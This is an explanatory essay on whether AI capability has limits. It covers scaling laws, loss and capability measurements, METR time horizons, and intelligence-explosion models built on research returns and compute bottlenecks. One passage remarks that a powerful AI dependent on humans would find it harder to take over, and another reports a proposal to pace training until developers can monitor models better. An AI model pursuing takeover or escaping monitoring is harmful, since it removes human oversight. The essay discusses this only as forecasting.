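With a suitable frame, a crane with twice the power can lift the same load twice as fast, as basic mechanics explains. It is less clear that computing power improves thinking in the same way, because there is no comparable law for how much better a plan becomes when the planner has twice the computing power. Researchers have to measure that relationship in AI itself, and once they have, the crane analogy adds nothing to the argument.

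The analogy with airliners has the same difficulty. Planes stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply with speed, sonic booms disturb people on the ground, and passengers gain little from arriving sooner. AI has a fair counterpart to drag, because each improvement has so far needed a large increase in computing power. It may also have a counterpart to sonic booms, if governments restrict systems that harm the public.

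But AI differs from airliners in two ways that make developers more likely to keep paying for improvement after the point where airlines stopped. A more capable AI can contribute to AI research, whereas a faster airliner doesn't help engineers design the next one. And an AI that is slightly better than its rivals at finding security flaws or trading stocks may win most of the contests between them, while an airline whose planes are 10% faster still takes its passengers to the same places.

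An analogy is more convincing when its conclusion is more modest. The most modest conclusion here is that biology does not mark the limit of what is possible. Cars can outrun any animal, which is enough to refute the general claim that nothing can outperform the best that evolution has produced. We no longer need the analogy to show this for thinking, since programs already play Go and prove theorems better than people do.

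Where machines outperform living things, the margin ranges from a small factor to a million or more. We therefore can't infer the margin on other tasks from cars or programs that play Go, and choosing any one case as a guide to intelligence would be arbitrary. These analogies are no better for predicting when machines might overtake us, since people had carts for thousands of years before they had a vehicle that could outrun a cheetah.

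### Narrow machines and general ability

Most machines that far outdo animals do only one job, so some skeptics expect AI to remain a collection of narrow tools. A 2022 satire mocks this argument by applying it to flight. Its narrator is unimpressed by airplanes because none can throw a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can, or stay as steady in a storm as a hummingbird. The narrator concludes that birds' jobs are safe, and that pigeons can retrain as pilots if planes ever begin to carry messages.

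Planes changed war and travel without doing most of what birds do. Similarly, an AI could transform the economy, or help someone kill millions of people, while still being worse than a child at tying shoelaces. A list of things that only people can do is therefore poor evidence that AI is harmless.

The satire is less helpful to someone who expects superintelligence, because planes still depend on people for fuel and repairs. A powerful AI that depended on people in the same way would have a much harder time taking over. But language models are already far more general than any airplane, so the comparison may not hold.

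Kevin Kelly (2017) makes the serious version of the skeptics' case in *The AI Cargo Cult*, where he argues that engineers can never optimize everything at once. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs, but none as well as a tool made for that job. He notes that machines as a group can beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He expects hundreds of kinds of artificial mind, each better than us in some ways but not all.

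Kelly's trade-off is real when resources are fixed. Adding blades to a pocketknife of a given size leaves less room for each one. But a machine with more resources can be better at everything than one with fewer. A modern phone takes better photographs, stores more music and calculates faster than the separate gadgets of 1990.

Software also avoids much of the trade-off that affects physical machines. Attaching a crane to a racing car would make both work worse, but a computer can store a chess program alongside one that predicts protein structures without harming either. A general system that ran the right program for each task would have the strengths of both. Kelly could reply that somebody still has to build the part that selects the right program, and that this may be the hardest part. That may make superintelligence difficult to build, but it isn't a reason to think it impossible.

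Kelly also argues that intelligence should have a limit, because no known physical quantity is infinite, and temperature, space and speed all have limits. He then asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

Humans could be at the maximum of intelligence, but Kelly's examples suggest otherwise. The highest temperature that current physics can describe is about 10^32 kelvin, while a human body is at about 310 kelvin. Physical limits like this don't depend on biology, so they are usually far from the values found in living things. A maximum exactly at human level would be a remarkable coincidence unless some process had pushed people up to it, and natural selection is an unconvincing candidate. Kelly says he could be wrong, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero.

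### Whether every exponential bends

Kelly complained in 2017 that there was no evidence of exponential growth in AI's abilities, only in the resources that went into them. Since then, METR has found that the length of programming tasks AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially. Skeptics now more often reply that exponential growth always slows eventually and levels off into an S-shaped curve, as the growth of bacteria in a dish does when the food runs out.

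In the physical world this is almost certainly true. It tells us surprisingly little, though, because the early part of an S-shaped curve contains almost no information about its height. A standard curve that starts at 1, roughly doubles in each period at first and levels off at *L* has the formula

*L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) × 2^(−*t*)),

where *t* is the number of periods. The table compares a ceiling of a thousand with a ceiling of a million.

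| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | About 31,700 |
| 20 | 999 | About 512,000 |

After five periods the curves differ by only 3%. Measurements of AI are far too noisy to detect such a gap. METR's estimate for a single model, for example, ranges from 5 to 66 hours. The gap becomes clear only once the lower curve is already bending.

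Forecasts of when a trend will level off are often too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the annual World Energy Outlook report repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power was about to level off, even as solar power kept growing. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data to forecast the likely path of AI, but the next model released departed from that forecast.

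These failures don't show that exponential growth will continue, either. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Cegłowski's engineer could have used it in 1965 to predict several more decades of ever-faster airliners. The rule depends on an assumption about how long such trends usually last, which nobody has shown to hold for technology.

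Progress can also continue after one technology levels off. Computers moved from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, then to chips, and each change allowed further progress. For airliners, the jet engine had no successor that airlines could afford to use. The shape of the earlier progress curves did not help distinguish these two cases.

Knowing the cause of a limit is much more useful. Suppose a processor gives off 30 watts of heat, this doubles with every two-year generation, and a fan can remove 130 watts. After two generations the chip gives off 120 watts, so its designers have about four years before they must find a different approach. A similar forecast for AI would have to identify what is running out, whether money, electricity, data or new ideas, and measure how much is left and how quickly developers are using it up.

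## What more computing power buys

Researchers have measured the returns to computing power better than those to any other input to AI. They can train many small models, record how prediction error falls as the models and their training data grow, and extrapolate to larger ones. The error clearly falls by less with each equal increase in computing power, but even a small fall can matter a great deal.

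### The scaling law

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The average error over a body of text is called the log-perplexity, or the loss, and lower is better.

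A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the size of the model and the amount of training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

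*E* is the irreducible error, the uncertainty that even an ideal predictor would have about the next token. The second term is the extra error of a model too small to match the ideal predictor. The third comes from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.

Making the model ten times larger divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, which is a 54% reduction, and leaves the other two terms unchanged. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term would fall from 0.083 to 0.038, but the total error would fall by only about 2%.

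The table shows what the formula predicts if the model and its training data both grow tenfold at each step. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so each step needs a hundred times as much computation as the last.

| Computing power, relative to Chinchilla | Error from limited size | Error from limited training | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
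| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
| 1 million | 0.008 | 0.024 | 1.72 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power removes about half of the remaining error above the floor, so returns diminish steeply. The lower rows are guesses, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most 16 billion parameters. They also noticed somewhat different trends for small and large models.

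The formula also shows how much computing power developers can waste by training too large a model on too little text. In an earlier study, a team led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Gopher, a model built in that period, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computing power, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it scored over 7 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam. According to the fitted formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would have predicted text no better than Chinchilla.

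### A floor on error and a ceiling on capability

*E* is a floor on prediction error, so if the fit is right, no model can get below 1.69 on this text. Even an ideal predictor would be as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. For Chinchilla, the equivalent number is 6.9. The small gap does not by itself show that language models are close to a ceiling.

The floor is an estimate from a fitted curve, not an observation, and other reasonable fits give different values. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original charts and got a floor of about 1.82, roughly halfway between the first estimate and Chinchilla's error.

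The floor also differs between kinds of text. Chinchilla needed 0.34 bits of information per byte (roughly one character) to predict code from GitHub and 0.87 for film subtitles. Code follows stricter rules, so it is more predictable.

The larger problem is that the average error over all tokens barely reflects performance on the few that require hard thinking. Suppose that in 10,000 tokens of text, only 10 depend on solving a difficult problem, and a new model raises its probability for each of those from 1% to 99%. The average error falls by 10 × ln(99) / 10,000, or about 0.005. This drop would be almost invisible on a chart of average error, even though the model has gone from nearly always failing at the difficult problem to nearly always solving it.

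A model that predicted human writing perfectly might exceed human ability. A chemist writing up an experiment already knows the result because she watched it happen, but a model predicting that result from the description of the method has to work it out. Doing that as well as the evidence allows could take far more skill than writing the report did.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a model's error can fail to reflect its ability. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite error on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable, because almost anything worth writing can be written without that letter.

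### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test data is a sample of OpenAI's own program code that the models did not train on, so the figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. The table gives the values he discusses in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with the average probability that each implies for the correct token. (The average is a geometric mean, which gives low probabilities more weight.)

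| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

A chatbot and a machine that resolves famous conjectures differ by only ten percentage points in the third column. Such gains compound over longer stretches of text. The model at 0.76 gives an actual 100-token passage of code a probability about 3.3 million (e^15) times as high as GPT-4 does.

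Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also admits that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at the earlier values. The scaling law therefore predicts a model's error much better than it predicts the model's abilities.

He does not know the lowest achievable log-perplexity either, but it must be above zero, since nobody can predict code with certainty. Pachocki thinks that progress will slow near this minimum, but that small improvements there will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The example of the 10 difficult tokens makes this plausible, because a model that has already learned the easy patterns can improve only on the hard ones. But some of what remains may be trivia, such as which of two equally good names a programmer chose for a variable.

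The recent fall in pretraining loss shows no sign of a floor. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

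Some of the acceleration could be an artifact, a concern that thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. The article also mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and that the test data is small. But that change came well before 2026, and results from two other companies also suggest that the acceleration is real. Microsoft's MAI-2 reached 0.819 on OpenAI's data with the same tokens, well below GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a markedly lower loss and a much higher capability score than its predecessors. The acceleration is probably real, though the exact factor of seven is not very reliable.

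Log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models were almost three years apart, and then fell sharply within months. Anyone who had seen only the curve up to GPT-5.2 might have thought it was near its floor.

### What prediction error leaves out

Models also became far more capable during those flat years. Log-perplexity measures only the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

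This was central to Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, who had proposed that developers agree not to pass certain values of log-perplexity until they can monitor their models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that limits based on loss alone have serious drawbacks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number.

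| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Both o1 and o3 learned to reason at length before answering, which Pachocki acknowledges raises capability without reducing log-perplexity. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

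GPT-4.5 is the most informative of the four because it did not reason at length, so comparing it with GPT-4o roughly isolates the effect of better prediction. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but reasoning produced a larger gain. A limit on log-perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

The same evidence weakens any forecast of a ceiling based on the scaling law, because developers could still improve the second stage of training if pretraining reached its floor. Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for this further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That is a guess, and some later gains probably depend on better pretraining. thezvi points out that it is also hard to credit a jump in ability to better pretraining alone. Mathematical ability jumped when log-perplexity fell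 to 0.76, but many other things about the models were improving at the same time.

### Step accuracy and task length

Small improvements in accuracy matter most in long tasks. According to Sinha and colleagues' formula, a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can finish tasks about ten times as long. Their experiments used artificial tasks, but METR's measurements allow a rough comparison with real work.

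A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the programming tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Understanding AI, the newsletter Lee writes for, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a 1,440-fold increase in about three years.

A model in which the chance of failure compounds with task length fits METR's data reasonably well. If the model is roughly right, it can convert a time horizon into the chance that an AI gets through work that would take a person one minute without making a mistake that causes the task to fail.

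| Time horizon | Doublings since 30 seconds | Chance of surviving one minute of work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0 | 25% |
| 8 minutes | 4 | 91.7% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 8 | 99.46% |
| 12 hours | 10.5 | 99.90% |
| 34 hours | 12 | 99.97% |

Going from 12 hours to 34 would almost triple the length of the tasks a model could take on, but the chance in the last column would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A test of one-minute tasks could hardly detect the difference.

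The result also depends on how often the user needs the model to succeed. By the same formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of almost 4 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. The 12-hour figure may be useful to a company that has to check every result anyway, but a company that can't tolerate mistakes can use the model only for much shorter tasks.

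These conversions are too simple in at least one respect, because a programming agent can run its code, see an error and fix it. The chance of surviving a minute therefore includes the chance of recovering later from a mistake made in that minute. A model that got better at recovering could complete longer tasks even if it made as many mistakes as before, provided it could recognize them.

### How the choice of scale bends the curve

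The last table describes the same progress in three ways. Plotted in hours, it curves steeply upward. Plotted in doublings, it can be a straight line, and plotted as accuracy per minute, it flattens just below 100%. Someone who believes AI is taking off and someone who believes it has hit a wall could each support their view with an accurate chart of the same models.

Researchers often pick the scale on which a trend is easiest to extend. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons because this makes the trend roughly straight. That is sensible for detecting a change in speed, but "steady progress" on the chart is exponential growth in hours.

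The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar difficulty. It has to combine easy and hard tests, so it estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. In the simplest version of such an index, a model whose ability exceeds a question's difficulty by *d* units answers it correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

Suppose a model improves in three steps of one unit each on the index. On questions it initially answers correctly half the time, its score rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%, so progress seems to slow. On questions three units harder, its score rises from 5% to 12%, 27% and 50%, so progress seems to accelerate. The three steps are equal on the index because its formula defines them that way, so we can't infer from it whether they were equally large improvements in intelligence.

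With that caution, progress by these measures has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the change around April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons, measured in doublings, sped up by about 40% around October 2024. Developers began to rely on reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the same time. Another Epoch analysis found acceleration on three of four measures, but these measures aren't fully independent confirmation, because they lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

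Log-perplexity was almost flat when the capability index sped up in 2024, and began to fall steeply only in 2026. This difference makes it hard to represent intelligence with one curve, but it makes sense if the first acceleration came mostly from reinforcement learning and the second partly from pretraining.

How far the best possible system would be above people depends entirely on the scale used to measure the gap. A program that makes a fatal mistake once in a million steps is less than a tenth of a percentage point more accurate per step than a person who makes one every thousand, but it can finish tasks a thousand times as long. Switching between hours, doublings and percentages doesn't change which of two models is better at a task, or which system is the best possible. But claims that intelligence can rise only "a little" above human level mean nothing until someone specifies the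 scale.

### Intelligence and the logarithm of resources

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Skeptics can use the claim to argue that AI will soon level off, because nobody can keep multiplying a budget by ten for long.

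There is decent evidence that more computing power brings diminishing returns. When a reasoning model gets a hundred times as much computation to answer each question, its score on a difficult test often rises from about 20% to 80%, though in some cases it levels off sooner. Under the scaling law for training, returns diminish faster than logarithmically, since each hundredfold increase in computation reduces the error by only half as much as the one before.

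But this claim depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose every tenfold increase in resources adds 10 points to an index, and every 10 points triples the length of task a model can complete. The model's score would then grow with the logarithm of resources, but a thousandfold increase in resources would also let it complete tasks 27 times as long, which seems much less like a limit.

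The claim also treats software as fixed. Raffel cites an Epoch estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a developer gets 2.8 times as much from the same hardware every year. Epoch also estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 14-fold a year.

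If intelligence grows with the logarithm of effective compute, exponential growth in effective compute produces steady progress. And if computing power stopped growing, progress would continue through better software alone at about two fifths of its previous speed, since log(2.8) is about two fifths of log(14). But software research needs computing power for experiments and would probably slow down too, so two fifths may be too optimistic.

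Computing power may already matter less than it did. Until 2023, added computing power seems to have improved language models more than better algorithms did. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

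For comparison, Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. The 2022 formula predicts that using 170 times as much computing power would lower the error only from 1.94 to about 1.80. Chinchilla got a third of the questions on MMLU wrong, while the models of 2026 write most of their developer's code. A fall of 0.14 seems unlikely to account for all of that improvement, so most of it probably came from better methods, including reinforcement learning. Hoffmann and colleagues had urged researchers to look for methods that raise the exponents in the formula, which would make every further increase in computing power help more.

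Even taken literally, the logarithm claim leaves room for much more intelligence. Forethought estimated that effective compute could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth. Training computation grew by about 4 orders of magnitude between GPT-2, which could just about write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-4. Better software over the same years perhaps brings the increase in effective compute to 6 orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude adds an equal amount of intelligence, there is room for nearly four more gains as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimate of 23 is very rough, and about half of it comes from software that nobody has invented yet.

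## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI improves

Much of the room for growth in effective compute lies in better software. If AI systems invent that software, each improvement also makes them better at inventing the next one. Progress could then speed up, unless new ideas become harder to find more quickly than the systems improve.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premise

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else.

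His conclusion requires more than a machine that can improve on its designers' work. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified a further premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But Chalmers grants that returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.

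Gains can also shrink without any limit on their total. If successive generations gain 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation's number), intelligence eventually passes any level, but it takes about 620 generations to double.

Chalmers needs the premise to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, but his evidence for it is thin. He notes that Alan Turing's design ability seems only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing were much worse at designing such systems, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater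 design ability.

### Felten's model

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave a reason to expect diminishing returns. The ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms had grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's rate of improvement might grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence, *I*:

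d*I*/d*t* = *k* log *I*.

Raising intelligence from 10 to 10,000 would then make improvement only four times as fast. Over a long time *T*, intelligence would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line, so it would keep rising without a ceiling but wouldn't explode. Felten found such returns very plausible in machine design, though he said we can't know for sure.

The straight line depends on the scale, however. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, if strength is defined so that a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. Chess programs' ratings rose linearly, by about 45 points a year over several decades, which means their strength grew exponentially, by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

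An intelligence explosion depends on how much sooner a better machine finds the next improvement, and neither scale measures this. Chess programs don't design their successors, so their ratings are weak evidence about it.

### Falling research productivity

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. For example, adjusted for inflation, every billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s.

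Thorstad also cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much progress a given amount of research produces. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 maintaining that pace took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.

Yudkowsky had discussed the history of chips in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His reply to arguments of this kind is that the researchers' brains stayed the same while the chips improved. If the researchers had run on the chips they designed, each new generation would also have sped up their research. He imagined minds a million times faster than ours, which could do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, and asked whether they would still take a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. They would still have to wait for factories, but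 they would surely design the chips faster. Yudkowsky did not claim to know how large the returns would be, and he called for precise models that historical data could refute.

Thorstad objects that ideas run out whoever looks for them, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher. That is true, but it doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Chip research effort rose 18-fold, a little over 4 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. The comparison is generous, because chip research also used better equipment and a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. But it shows that output can grow much faster than effort even when research productivity falls steeply.

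### How *r* determines the speed

Researchers call this ratio *r*. For AI, it is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, doubling software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. To double efficiency, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But each time there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time a doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is therefore

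2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.59 times as much research as the last. With twice as many researchers, it takes about 0.79 times as long, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that better software now doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. The table assumes that the first doubling takes that long and that *r* stays constant.

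| *r* | Second doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.6 months | 20 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.7 | 6.1 months | 20 years | 411 years |

### Estimates of *r*

The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared growth in the number of published papers in three fields of AI, a proxy for research effort, with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval ran from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both included values below 1, with the wider running from about 0.4 to 2.7. Each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last if *r* were 0.4, and about two thirds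 as long if it were 2.7.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because they miss ideas borrowed from other fields and don't show how much computing power the research used. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth after 2022. Its computing budget doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times, while training efficiency doubled about 1.6 times. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. On these figures, combined effort doubled about 1.67 times a year, so *r* is 1.6/1.67, or about 0.96. This method counts only effort inside the company, although OpenAI also benefits from outside research.

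Using the estimates based on papers, Chan and colleagues calculated that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months if AI did all the research and no other bottleneck appeared.

That calculation also depends on how well research can be divided among many workers. In its formula, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. The average estimate of λ (lambda) is 1.40, so twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, because people working at the same time usually duplicate some of one another's work, and Ord gives 1 as the highest value λ can take in the standard model. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

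The true *r* could also be higher or lower than the estimates. Computing power grew quickly during the period they cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger machines, which would make the estimates too high. But most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, which would make them too low. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, not how many automated researchers they can run.

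Another problem with the simplest model is that it treats AI progress as adding researchers rather than improving them. An unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would discover very little. If one brilliant researcher can do what a million mediocre ones cannot, improvements in quality could accelerate research far more than the model implies. METR (2026) considers the effect of greater capability on the rate of algorithmic progress to be the most uncertain link in the feedback loop.

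More elaborate forecasts often have equally weak foundations. One critic of Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess.

### Whether computing power limits research

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so adding more researchers may only lengthen the wait for chips. This is probably the most serious objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

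Suppose, as in Ho and Whitfill's second method, that computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and labor for one third. In a standard economic formula, research output is then proportional to

computing power^(2/3) × labor^(1/3).

A thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would produce only ten times as much research. This divides the effective value of *r* by three. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.63, and the OpenAI estimate falls to about 0.3. All are below 1, so progress would slow with each doubling.

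An even stronger version of the objection is that labor and computing power can barely replace each other. Tom Davidson of Forethought describes it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. If the two inputs have equal weight, one common formula gives a maximum speedup of 2^5, or 32, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. But this limit applies only to the speed of progress, and it is high. At 30 times today's pace, three decades of progress would take one year.

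Whether researchers can substitute careful thought for computing power depends on the experiments they need. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that an intelligence explosion requires labor to substitute easily for computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software does not remove that obstacle, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

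Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Some ideas show their value only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. But scaling laws let researchers predict the error of large models from small ones, and AI researchers might find better methods. They could also choose projects that need fewer experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover, which would provide much better evidence than trends from a period when staff and computing power grew together.

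Data and time could be bottlenecks too. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't make the chips run faster. METR considers several such obstacles but does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### AI's share of AI research

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company estimates that AI completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

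The speedup from automating these shares depends on how much work is left for people. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the job would take 74% as long, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single bottleneck can prevent an explosion. The arithmetic also implies that the last few tasks to be automated could bring most of the acceleration.

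AI still can't do some of those tasks. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

Full automation would also bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues consider the figure uncertain by a factor of ten either way. It assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models.

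If computing power for experiments is scarce, the jump in researchers would add much less research. Under the formula with labor raised to the power of one third, 10,000 times as many researchers would produce about 22 times as much research. Even if *r* were well below 1, that could cause a burst of rapid progress before the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down.

### Why *r* does not determine the final height

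A high *r* makes software improve quickly, but it doesn't determine how far software can improve. Suppose two AI projects start with the same efficiency and both take 4.5 months to double it for the first time. The first project has an *r* of 1.5 and reaches its limit, 16 times the starting level, in about 13 months. The second has an *r* of 0.7 and a much higher limit. It takes about 30 months to reach the same level, then overtakes the first.

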